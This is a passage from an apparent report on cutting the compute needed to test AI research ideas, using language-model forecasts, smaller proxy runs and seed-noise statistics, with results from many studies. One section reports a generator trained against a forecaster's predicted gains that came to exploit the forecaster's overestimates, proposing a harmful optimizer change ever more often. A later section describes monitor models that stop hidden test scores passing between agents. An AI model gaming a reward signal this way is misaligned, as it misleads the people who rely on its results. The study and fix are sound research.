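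It also leaves out ways that discoveries depend on each other. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that a human discovery can create new openings for agents, and that people can direct their search instead of picking at random. Evolutionary search attempts this in a limited way by using earlier results to decide where to look next.

The basic model assumes that progress depends only on effort spent searching and leaves out the compute needed for experiments. But in their sketches of how different parts of AI development might look, Cunningham and Shetty draw pre-training as a tree with most of its apples near the top. They suggest this is because finding out whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. They expect agents to do well at improving prompts and agent software, which are easy to test repeatedly. An improvement can therefore be out of an agent's reach either because the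 agent would never think of it or because the experiments that would lead to it are too expensive.

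## Predicting results without running the experiment

A language model can serve as a verifier by forecasting how an experiment will turn out, which usually takes far less compute than a training run. It reads a proposal, and sometimes the code, and returns a predicted score or a preference between two ideas. In the two-stage calculation above, a screen with ρ = 0.70 followed by ten runs did nearly as well as running a thousand ideas. Such accuracy may be hard to reach, since the human reviewers' scores in the last section correlated with results at only 0.17.

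Many studies measure pairwise accuracy, which is how often the forecaster picks the better of two ideas. If forecasts and outcomes are jointly normal, it depends on ρ as follows:

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a ρ of 0.31, 70% to 0.59, and 80% to 0.81. The conversion overstates a forecaster's ρ if researchers leave out pairs with nearly equal results, as they often do.

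### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas from conference papers. The two ideas in each pair had been compared in the same paper on at least three benchmarks, and the one that won on more of them counted as better. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the forecasting model's training cutoff. Their system, GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the training pairs and given summaries of related papers, picked the better idea in 77% of test pairs. By the formula, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.75.

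GPT-4.1 scored 52% without fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and counted a changed answer as wrong, so random guessing each time would score 25%. The model may therefore have had some skill that its sensitivity to order concealed, although they describe its score as no better than guessing. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same pairs raised its score only from 45% to 54%, so past results seem to help mainly a model that already has knowledge of the field.

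For a human comparison, 25 researchers in natural-language processing judged 45 pairs chosen to be difficult. Five specialists judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best specialist on each topic, identified after the fact, reached only 60%. The seven-pair difference between the system and the majority vote could be chance, but the experts' votes gave no sign that they could predict the results.

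Published pairs also differ from a generator's pool of candidates, because the losing idea in a paper is usually an established method, while many of a generator's ideas would never be published. Wen and colleagues therefore tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas from the ideation study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto. An AI agent had written half of the ideas, and researchers had since carried them all out. Excluding ties, the system correctly predicted whether an idea would beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and the true ρ could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.8.

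A much smaller model can learn the task too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 labelled pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on most of them chose correctly on 77.1% of the 869 test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was right on 71% of the pairs with the closest results and about 85% of the others.

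The test ideas were new to the model, but they came from the same years and kinds of leaderboards as the training ideas. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, the same model scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. It is hard to tell how much skill remained, because Mule and colleagues also counted changed answers as wrong, so guessing would score between 25% and 50%, depending on how often the guesser repeated its answer.

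Another version of the model, trained to reason before answering, did slightly better on the other fields (49.1%) and scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs. But its written reasons had become nearly empty, so a researcher could not have checked its forecasts by reading them. For example, it would prefer an idea for being more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

### Predicting the size of the change

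A preference between two ideas doesn't show whether the better one is worth running. One part of *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' research skill, asks for a predicted score instead, as did Bansal and colleagues. They used eight past Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, with tasks such as recognizing dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Three models each started from a middling solution to every task, proposed four changes, and then proposed two further changes to each of the four results. The same models implemented and ran all 288 ideas, with a 15-minute limit for each. Removing failed runs and unusable predictions left 269.

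Five leading models then predicted the new score from the task, the current code and score, the idea, and the code that implemented it. To combine results across tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on the same task.

| Model | R² | √R² | Correct direction | Predicted change per 1σ of actual change | Actual change per 1σ of predicted change |
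|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 82% | 0.61σ | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 78% | 0.57σ | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 76% | 0.56σ | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 72% | 0.25σ | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 69% | 0.21σ | 0.62σ |

R² is the share of the variance that predictions and outcomes have in common, and its square root is the correlation ρ. The selection formula implies that the idea a model ranks highest yields, on average, a fraction ρ of the best idea's gain over the average idea. Opus 5.5 explains only half of the variance but should capture 70% of that gain. This figure is calculated from R², and no model in the study chose from a large pool. It holds only if the forecasts are as accurate for the top-ranked ideas as for the rest.

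Bansal and colleagues found that every model underestimated large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ on average and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ. Any forecaster with incomplete information should do this, since it can't know which ideas will be exceptional. A researcher choosing what to run needs the reverse, the average real gain for a given predicted gain. The last column shows this, calculated as R² divided by the column before it. When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 1σ, the real gain averages 0.80σ, and the other models' predictions overstate the real gain by more. Neither bias changes a model's ranking of the ideas, but a system that weighs predicted gains against the price of a run should scale them down first.

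Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on a tabular data task to 0.02 on classifying leaves, where its ranking would have been almost useless. With only about 34 ideas per task, some of this spread is due to chance. Still, a researcher starting on a new problem would not know how accurate the predictions would be.

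More reasoning improved predictions only for the three strongest models. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1, and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. The improvement for Opus 5.5 increases the expected gain from selection by about 18%, roughly as much as enlarging a pool from 1,000 ideas to 10,000. Each of the two weaker models did about equally well at every setting. None of the three models that had written ideas favored its own, which is reassuring for a system that uses one model to both generate and screen ideas.

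These results may look better than they would in a real search, because Bansal and colleagues asked the models to design half of their ideas to make the score worse. Mixing good and bad ideas spreads the outcomes more widely, which makes them easier to rank. If the outcomes in a real search had half the variance and the predictions were just as noisy, Opus 5.5's R² would fall from 0.49 to 0.32 and its ρ from 0.70 to 0.57. The bad ideas had to be plausible, though, and some improved the score. For example, GPT-6 Astra suggested a much stronger constraint on a dog-breed classifier to harm it. Opus 5.5 predicted a loss of 1.29σ, but the score improved by 1σ.

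Another error has the opposite effect, making the forecasts look less accurate than they were. Each idea ran only once, so part of the unexplained variance is training noise that no forecaster could have predicted. All eight tasks were also small problems, very different from training a large language model.

### Running an experiment when the forecast is uncertain

Forecasts have already made research agents more efficient. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had an agent write 15 possible next steps at a time. A language model then compared them in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. Over 20 machine-learning tasks with 24 hours each, the average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. The agent reached 0.684 in just under 15 hours.

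Foster and colleagues also measured what perfect short-term choices would achieve by running all 15 candidates at every step, without counting the extra time. This scored 0.748, so the forecasts captured about 42% of the possible improvement. They asked language models to rank the candidates because the models' predictions of absolute scores had been unreliable in early trials.

An agent can also use the forecaster's confidence to decide when a real run is necessary. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model compare two solutions and state how confident it was. The model was right on 61.5% of 18,438 pairs, and more often when it was more confident. Their agent used a confidence threshold when discarding candidates before running them. This agent reached the ordinary agent's performance six times as fast and ended up 6% ahead.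 The model's forecasts were much weaker for longer lists of solutions, where their rank correlation with the real results was only about 0.23.

Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *MLE-World* and predicted everything a program would print. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, also called MLE-World, on 497,056 logged programs, more than half of which had crashed. The model reads a program, the list of installed software, a summary of the data and the time limit. It then predicts, in order, the type of error (if any), the text the program will print (including its training log or error message), the validation score, and whether the program will produce a valid output file.

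MLE-World's confidence score comes from its first prediction, which selects one of 82 labels, one for "no error" and the rest for types of error. The score is the probability the model assigns to the selected label. It measures certainty about whether and how the program will fail, and doesn't directly measure certainty about the validation score. In tests, though, the predicted validation scores were also more accurate when confidence was high.

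At each step of a search, the agent writes four candidate programs and MLE-World predicts the output of each. A selection rule then uses the predictions to pick one program or to combine several into a new one. Next, a gate decides whether to run it:

- If MLE-World predicts that the program will run out of time, the agent skips the run.
- If it predicts a new best validation score, the agent always runs the program.
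- Otherwise, the agent runs the program only if confidence is below a threshold, which is 0.50 for predicted successes and 0.56 or 0.83 for predicted failures, depending on the selection rule.

The threshold is higher for failures because a crash usually takes seconds, while a successful program has to finish training. When the agent skips a run, it revises the program as if the predicted output were real. Real runs decide which program it submits, so an overly optimistic forecast wastes a run but can't get a program submitted. A good program that MLE-World confidently underrates may never run at all. One of the five selection rules is meant to prevent this by giving extra credit to candidates with uncertain forecasts.

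Ko and colleagues tested the predictions on 1,700 programs left out of training. A language model judged that the predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of them, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models that were only prompted. The predicted validation score was within 5% of the real one in 78.1% of cases. But always predicting the median score of earlier programs on the same task was that accurate in 55.2% of cases, so much of the accuracy comes from knowing the typical scores for a task. An error of 5% is also larger than many improvements worth finding. Programs that ran out of time were the hardest to predict, with matches in only 46% of cases.

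They then ran 12-hour searches on 17 MLE-bench tasks, three times per task. The ordinary agent reached the 45.4th percentile of human competitors on average and spent 9.9 hours of each search executing programs. With MLE-World and the gate, the best selection rule reached the 55.4th percentile, a relative gain of 22.1%, with 5.7 hours of execution. Because this was the best of ten settings (five rules, each with and without the gate), the 22.1% probably includes some luck. All ten settings beat the ordinary agent, and their average was the 50.8th percentile, a relative gain of 12%.

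The gate cut execution time by 30–40% compared with the same rules without it, with little clear change in the results. Skipping runs at random would also save some of that time. In a separate test with one rule, the gate used 19% less execution than random skipping and reached a similar final score.

MLE-World was trained on all 17 tasks, with an average of about 29,000 earlier programs for each. The test programs were new, but the ordinary agent had no access to the earlier ones. On three tasks that Ko and colleagues kept out of training, the share of matching outputs fell from 77.9% to 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for the best prompted model.

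Running those earlier programs also took time. If each took only a minute on average, they used about 8,300 hours in total. The best setting saved about four hours per search, so recovering that time would take roughly 1,900 more searches on the same tasks. An organization that already has the logs can use them without rerunning the programs, but few researchers have tens of thousands of results on the problem they are trying to solve.

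### Ideas unlike past ones

A forecaster can also learn from far fewer results if they are in its prompt. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 2,653 experiments in nine settings, including small language model training, reinforcement learning for coding and inference speed. The experiments took 171,862 GPU-hours, or about 65 each. Claude Opus 5 predicted the effects of changes it had not seen. Across five settings, its predictions had an average rank correlation with the results of 0.51 without experiment records in its prompt and 0.77 with records from the same setting.

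Records from other settings helped less than records from the same setting. In five settings that involved training small language models from scratch, adding 244 records from the other four settings raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. Extra reasoning did not make up for a lack of records. In one of these settings, the model reached a correlation of 0.65 with maximum reasoning and no records, but 0.89 with minimal reasoning and records from the same setting.

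The advantage was smaller in a search over several rounds. With 24 experiments to choose in total, starting with records from the same setting raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and records from other settings raised it by 11.6%. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit when models had to predict the rest of a training run from its first fifth. Giving them related runs reduced the error on loss curves by 39%, but none of the forecasters could reliably predict which runs would fail.

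Past results can mislead when the new situation differs in one important way. Wang and colleagues give the example of a variant of Muon, the optimizer that came out of the speedrun, in a setting called NanoChat. A simple statistical method that looks for similar past experiments predicted that the variant would improve the model, because most of the similar changes recorded in other settings had done so. But NanoChat's standard recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any records.

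Forecasting gets harder when the idea generator is trained on the forecasts, because its ideas move away from the experiments in the forecaster's prompt. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a generator to propose improvements to small language models. The reward was mostly the gain predicted by GPT-6 Sol, which had the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt. Early in training, the forecasts ranked pairs of the generator's ideas correctly 72% of the time. By the end, with the same 100 results in the prompt, accuracy had fallen to 37%, below the 50% expected from chance.

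Accuracy can fall below 50% because training reinforces ideas that the forecaster overrates. In one case, GPT-6 Sol predicted that an optimizer change would clearly help, but it was harmful. The generator then proposed the change increasingly often, until the change made up 79% of its ideas for the model concerned.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues paused the training several times, tested the ideas that the forecaster rated highest, and added the results to its prompt. The forecaster's accuracy then stayed at 61% or above, and the share of ideas with the harmful optimizer change fell to 8%. With 200 real experiments in total, the generator's ideas reduced the target models' prediction error by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte. The average reduction was 10.8 thousandths when the later tests used randomly chosen new ideas instead. Testing the top-rated ideas works better because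 it exposes the overestimates that training is about to reinforce.

The 200 experiments cost about $200 each, and together with all the forecasts they cost $40,100. Lin and colleagues estimate that running all 25,600 ideas in a typical training process of this kind would cost over $16 million. Forecasting therefore replaces most of the experiments but still requires a few hundred, which cost more as the model gets larger. At $8,330 each, the price of the largest run in the earlier budget example, 200 experiments would cost about $1.7 million.

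A developer who can't afford that many large runs would have to train the forecaster on results from smaller models. Wang and colleagues' evidence for such transfer comes only from models of roughly 100 to 190 million parameters, so it doesn't show whether a forecaster trained on small experiments can predict what will work in a model a thousand times larger.

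## Smaller and shorter experiments as cheap checks

A researcher who doesn't trust a forecast can run the experiment at a smaller scale instead. In a proxy experiment, the researcher trains a smaller model, uses less data or stops the run early, and assumes that the best recipe in the small test will also be the best at full size. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, and developers usually increase the data in proportion to the model, so a model a tenth of the size takes about a hundredth of the compute to train.

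The result of a small experiment is again an imperfect score. Here ρ is the correlation between the results of small and large experiments, which depends heavily on the kind of idea.

### Successive halving

Successive halving is a simple way to spend little on bad ideas and more on promising ones. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) applied it to choosing training settings:

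1. Give every idea a short run of the same length.
2. Discard the half with the worst results.
3. Double the run length for the rest, and repeat until one idea remains.

With 64 ideas, the first round has 64 runs of one unit, the second has 32 runs of two units, and the sixth and last has 2 runs of 32 units. Each round uses 64 units, so the whole search uses 384. Running all 64 ideas for 32 units each would take 2,048. The saving grows with the number of ideas. With 1,024 ideas, ten rounds use 10,240 units, about a fiftieth of what running every idea at full length would take, but each run in the first round is then only 1/512 the length of a full run.

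The method works only if early rankings at least roughly predict late ones. The best of 64 ideas is typically about 2.3σ better than average, and it only has to rank in the top half in the first round. Under the normal model, it does so 91% of the time if the correlation between first-round and final results is 0.5, and 77% of the time if it is 0.3.

The main danger in judging a run before it ends is rejecting an idea that starts slowly. Most training recipes lower the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) towards the planned end of the run, and this can change which recipe is ahead. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that the loss curves of two optimizers (the algorithms that compute those updates) could cross several times as the learning rate fell, so they recommend comparing only finished runs.

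Continuing the surviving runs from where they stopped would cut the compute for the 64-idea search from 384 units to 224, but it would mean comparing unfinished runs. Restarting each survivor with a complete schedule of the new length avoids that problem but uses the full 384 units. Even finished short runs can be misleading. In the same study, the optimizer Muon did best with up to four times the standard amount of data for the model's size, but two other optimizers did better at eight times the standard amount.

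### Ranking datasets with small models

Small experiments work better for choosing training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. They repeated the runs with three random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data, but stopped most of the repeats below the largest size early. They measured how often a small model's results correctly predicted which of two datasets would give the 1-billion-parameter model higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

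Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the pairs right, which is a ρ of about 0.81 by the conversion used for forecasts. Each of these runs needed about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run, so testing all 25 datasets takes about half the compute of one large run. Adopting the winner would gain about 1.6σ, compared with 2.0σ from testing all 25 with large runs.

Unfinished runs were as informative as finished runs that used the same compute, so successive halving should work well here. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to several model sizes and extrapolating it, and none was better than ranking the datasets at one size. Extrapolation can in principle predict that one dataset will overtake another as models get larger, which a ranking at a single size can't, but the fitted curves weren't accurate enough for this to help.

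The share of correct decisions depended heavily on what was measured. Small models answer almost no programming problems correctly, so their accuracy is a poor guide to the data. But the probability they assign to the correct answer does vary, and using it raised the share of correct decisions on two programming benchmarks from near chance to about 80%. On five benchmarks, including those two, this kind of measurement gave more than 80% correct decisions with 0.01% of the large run's compute. It did not help with two mathematics benchmarks.

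*Signal and Noise* (2025) used the same collection of models to explain why some benchmarks work better than others. It divided the spread of scores between datasets by the noise within each run. This ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often small models made the right decision, while neither the spread nor the noise was informative alone. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which also builds on these models, reports that loss on general text is a poor substitute because it correlates weakly with benchmark performance at small model sizes.

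All of these comparisons used the same training settings for every dataset, whereas a developer would tune the settings to the chosen data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* They ranked 23 datasets using models of 70 to 125 million parameters and compared the results with rankings from larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, tuned separately for each dataset. At ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75. In one case, slightly increasing the learning rate reversed the order of two versions of the same dataset.

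A simple approximation shows how that can happen. One update with learning rate η reduces the validation loss by about

ηa − η²b/2

Here a measures how well the update from the training data also works for the validation data, and b measures how sharply the loss curves along that update. If one dataset has a = 1.0 and b = 4, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 1, the first reduces the loss more at η = 0.01, but the second reduces it more at η = 0.1.

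At very low learning rates, only *a* matters, and it predicts well how datasets rank after tuning. When Wang, Wu and colleagues cut the small models' learning rate to between a tenth and a hundredth of its usual value, or less, the rank correlation rose above 0.92. Under the normal model, that corresponds to choosing correctly in about 88% of pairs, up from 78% at a correlation of 0.75. Small models trained this way rank the data well even though they perform poorly. The same method doesn't work for comparing optimizers, because a researcher has to test an optimizer at the learning rates it will actually use.

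Measuring how well a proxy works is itself expensive. The DataDecide models took about 820,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $2 million at the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, even though the largest had only 1 billion parameters.

### An optimizer whose advantage seemed to shrink

Optimizers are a harder case. Wen, Hall and colleagues carefully tuned eleven of them and tested them on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Badly tuned baselines accounted for much of the twofold speedup that many earlier papers had claimed over AdamW, the standard optimizer. Changing only AdamW's learning rate in one widely copied recipe let a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast.

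The best new optimizers, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A curve fitted to these results predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. A developer would have overestimated Muon by relying on the smallest models, but would have dropped it after extrapolating the trend.

Later work suggests that dropping Muon would have been a mistake. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tuned Muon on a model of 190 million parameters and then used rules to adjust its settings for larger models. Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters when they used the right rules for the learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training).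 It was less than 1.1 times as fast at that size when they used rules that work well for AdamW.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang et al., 2026) also changed how weight decay works. Its method, Hyperball, holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon, and the advantage grew with longer training. In a single comparison at 8 billion parameters, it finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. But Hyperball does slightly worse than ordinary weight decay early in training and overtakes it only as the learning rate falls, so successive halving with unfinished runs could easily have eliminated it.

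The two groups used different setups, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results hard to reconcile fully. Still, both groups attribute the shrinking advantage to settings that should have changed with model size. A small experiment tests an idea together with its settings, and researchers can't learn how those settings should change with model size from experiments at only one size.

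Small experiments become much more useful once researchers have a rule for how the best settings change with scale. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) extends the Hyperball approach with rules for the model's width, depth and training length. For example, the best learning rate is proportional to the number of training tokens to the power −0.32, so it roughly halves when the data increases tenfold. With these rules, a learning rate tuned on a model with 208 million active parameters worked up to 6 × 10²¹ operations of training compute. At that scale, the method was 1.58 times as efficient as a strong Muon baseline, and its advantage had grown with each increase in scale.

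### Improvements that depend on scale

Some ideas would gain or lose value with scale even if every setting were ideal. Suppose that the reducible part of a model's loss (the part that more training can remove) falls as compute to the power −α with the old recipe and −β with the new one. The compute that the old recipe needs to match the new one, divided by what the new one uses, then changes with the new recipe's compute C as

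C^(β/α − 1)

If α and β are equal, the new recipe saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. If β is 10% larger than α, the ratio grows as C^0.1 and doubles with every thousandfold increase in compute. An idea that doubles the compute needed to reach a given loss in a small experiment would then break even at a thousand times the experiment's compute and halve the compute needed at a million times.

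In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in the history of language models. An earlier estimate put the total gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. When they removed known improvements one at a time from small models, these accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total. Testing ideas separately also exaggerated their combined value. Multiplying the individual gains gave 21.7-fold, but the measured gain from the combination was 7.9-fold.

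Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers, the basis of current language models, and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at several sizes up to 29 million parameters. The Transformers' advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 models gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to Transformers. A better balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, added a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

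The 352-fold figure comes from extending curves for tiny models across several orders of magnitude, so it is sensitive to small errors in the exponents. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the difference between the exponents was 25% smaller or larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says that a few scale-dependent changes may have produced much of the measured progress.

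A gain that grows with scale can still be visible at a small scale. Transformers already far outperformed LSTMs in models small enough to train on a few GPUs, so a small experiment would have selected them, even though it would have greatly underestimated their advantage at larger scales. Chinchilla scaling is a better example of an improvement that small experiments miss. The earlier rule for balancing model size and data gave similar results to the new one in the range where researchers had originally tested it, and did worse only beyond that range. Part of the error in the earlier rule came from using models that were too small.

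The record of past progress may also understate the problem. If an idea did badly in small experiments but would have won at a large scale, developers probably never scaled it up, so the record would not include it.

### Noise between seeds

Small experiments save money only if a researcher can tell a real gain from random variation between seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model several times on 200 million tokens, changing only the seeds. The final loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008.

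Let s be this standard deviation and δ the gain a researcher wants to detect. If the researcher runs both the baseline and the new recipe n times, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). To accept 90% of ideas with a gain of δ and only 5% of ideas with no effect, the rates used in the earlier example of false positives, the researcher needs

n = 2 · (1.28 + 1.64)² · s²/δ² ≈ 17 · s²/δ²

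The table uses s = 0.008 and assumes a loss of 3.25, about that of the baseline in Si and colleagues' pre-training search. It converts each gain to compute using an estimate, cited by Qiu and colleagues, that loss falls as compute to the power −0.05. By that estimate, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 20% more compute.

| Gain in loss | Compute it is worth | Runs of each recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 12% | 3 |
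| 0.01 | 6% | 11 |
| 0.005 | 3% | 44 |
| 0.0025 | 1.5% | 175 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. With only a few runs, the researcher also has to estimate the noise, which raises the number needed somewhat. If many ideas share one thoroughly measured baseline, each idea needs about half as many runs.

The same pattern appears in fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that, for a 35-billion-parameter model, detecting a 6.3-percentage-point difference in accuracy would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40. The variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the paper tested.

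Other training runs are less noisy. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) used three seeds per recipe on a small model trained on 10 billion tokens and clearly detected a difference of 0.015. Its test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 0.003. At that noise level, detecting a gain of 0.005 takes about 6 runs of each recipe instead of 44. Even so, the paper describes repeating every run at every scale as computationally prohibitive.

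Repeats are particularly rare for larger models. One exception is *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), which used three seeds for nearly all its main comparisons at sizes up to 3.1 billion parameters. The idea it tested was disappointing, and for one version the repeats were enough to rule out any gain above 0.0049 at the smallest of three training budgets and above 0.0003 at the largest. A researcher can abandon an idea with much more confidence after a result like that than after one unsuccessful run.

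Every repeat uses compute that could have tested another idea. The next table divides 100 runs between ideas and repeats and shows the expected gain from adopting the idea with the best average. The result depends on how the noise s compares with σ, the spread in the ideas' true values.

| Runs per idea | Ideas | Gain if s = σ/3 | Gain if s = σ | Gain if s = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.38σ | 1.77σ | 0.79σ |
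| 2 | 50 | 2.19σ | 1.84σ | 0.96σ |
| 5 | 20 | 1.85σ | 1.70σ | 1.12σ |
| 10 | 10 | 1.53σ | 1.47σ | 1.12σ |

When ideas differ by much more than the noise, testing a new idea is more useful than repeating a test. Repeats become more useful late in a search, when the remaining ideas differ less.

But spreading the repeats evenly wastes runs. When s = σ, a researcher could run 60 ideas once each and then give the best ten four more runs each. This also takes 100 runs but gains about 2.0σ, more than any even split.

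Noise does the most harm when a researcher extrapolates a trend. Suppose a researcher runs the old and new recipes once each at two scales, one with ten times the compute of the other, and extends the trend to a thousand times the larger scale. With s = 0.008 at both scales, seed noise alone would typically make the predicted compute saving wrong by a factor of about 1.4, which is as large as Muon's advantage over AdamW. Four runs of each recipe at each scale would reduce the error to a factor of about 1.2, if the trend continues.

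### Which ideas need a large run

The case for small experiments is strongest for changes to data and settings. In one modest example, Karpathy's agent found 20 changes that produced an 11% speedup when applied to a larger model than the one the agent had used, although the larger model was still fairly small (Fortune, 2026).

Better data may also account for much of the progress in training. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports experiments that combined model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model recipes. The article quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observes that automated researchers could find many such data improvements simply by training on different data and measuring the results.

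But the same article explains why these figures may not apply to the largest models. Strict filtering helps small models because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. A large model trained on the same filtered data would have to repeat it many times, which can be worse than using more text of lower quality. A small experiment would not reveal this unless it also limited the supply of data.

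Small runs also reveal little about problems that appear only in large ones. Many changes to model recipes have mattered mainly because they kept long runs on large clusters stable. In the study that extended Hyperball, two architecture changes improved the loss less as compute increased, but they prevented spikes in the network's internal values. A small test that measured only loss would have overestimated how much the changes improve loss at larger scale and missed their effect on spikes.

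*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. It also points out that small experiments alone can't establish whether such a prediction will hold. Someone has to check it at a larger scale, which Si and colleagues didn't do in their searches.

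Small experiments can therefore remove most of the cost of choosing among familiar kinds of changes, but not the cost of the final check. Suppose a developer tests each of 1,000 ideas with the $8.33 run used earlier, retests the best 30 in runs 30 times larger, and then compares the best of those with the baseline in two runs, each 1,000 times larger than the first. This costs about $32,500, half of it for the last two runs, compared with $8.3 million for testing every idea at the largest size.

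With one run of each recipe, the smallest gain that last comparison can reliably detect is equivalent to about 20% of the compute if s is 0.008, or about 8% if s is 0.003. Most improvements in a mature training recipe are smaller than that, so the developer would have to adopt them based on the smaller runs or test many of them together.

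## Using more reasoning to choose fewer experiments

Forecasts and small runs reduce the compute needed to check an idea. A research agent can also try to run fewer checks by thinking longer about what the last experiment showed and which one to run next. If this lets it reach the same result with half the GPU time for experiments, inference compute has replaced the other half.

*TasteVal* measures that exchange directly. Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research built it to test research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Its problems are fixed, so it tests only design and interpretation. It compares language models with human experts by how much GPU time each needs to reach a given score, so the result depends on what the experiments achieved, not on a reviewer's opinion of the plan.

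### Separating the choices from the code

An agent that writes its own code can fail because its ideas are poor or because its programs crash. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore split the work between two roles. The Researcher, which is either the model under test or a human expert, describes an experiment in words and never writes or sees code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements the description, runs it and reports the measurements without interpreting them. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder marks the experiment as failed instead of filling the gap. Two more models check the messages in each direction, so the Researcher can't dictate code and the Coder can't pass on research advice or hidden test scores.

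Each attempt has one H100, an Nvidia data-center GPU, which runs one experiment at a time. The attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours in total. Idle GPU time doesn't count towards the 40 hours and tokens are unlimited, so a Researcher can think for as long as the 120 hours allow. Every submission gets a validation score, which the Researcher sees, and a hidden test score. The Researcher marks one submission as official, and that submission's test score is the final result.

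The eight tasks include selecting pre-training data, fine-tuning models, and making models resist adversarial prompts. They are secret, to keep solutions out of training data, but the paper describes an example task that isn't in the benchmark. In it, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a 33.5-million-parameter model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss on clean text in all nine languages. The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu, but both languages count equally in the score, so the Researcher must decide how strictly to filter the German pages and how many times to repeat the Zulu ones.

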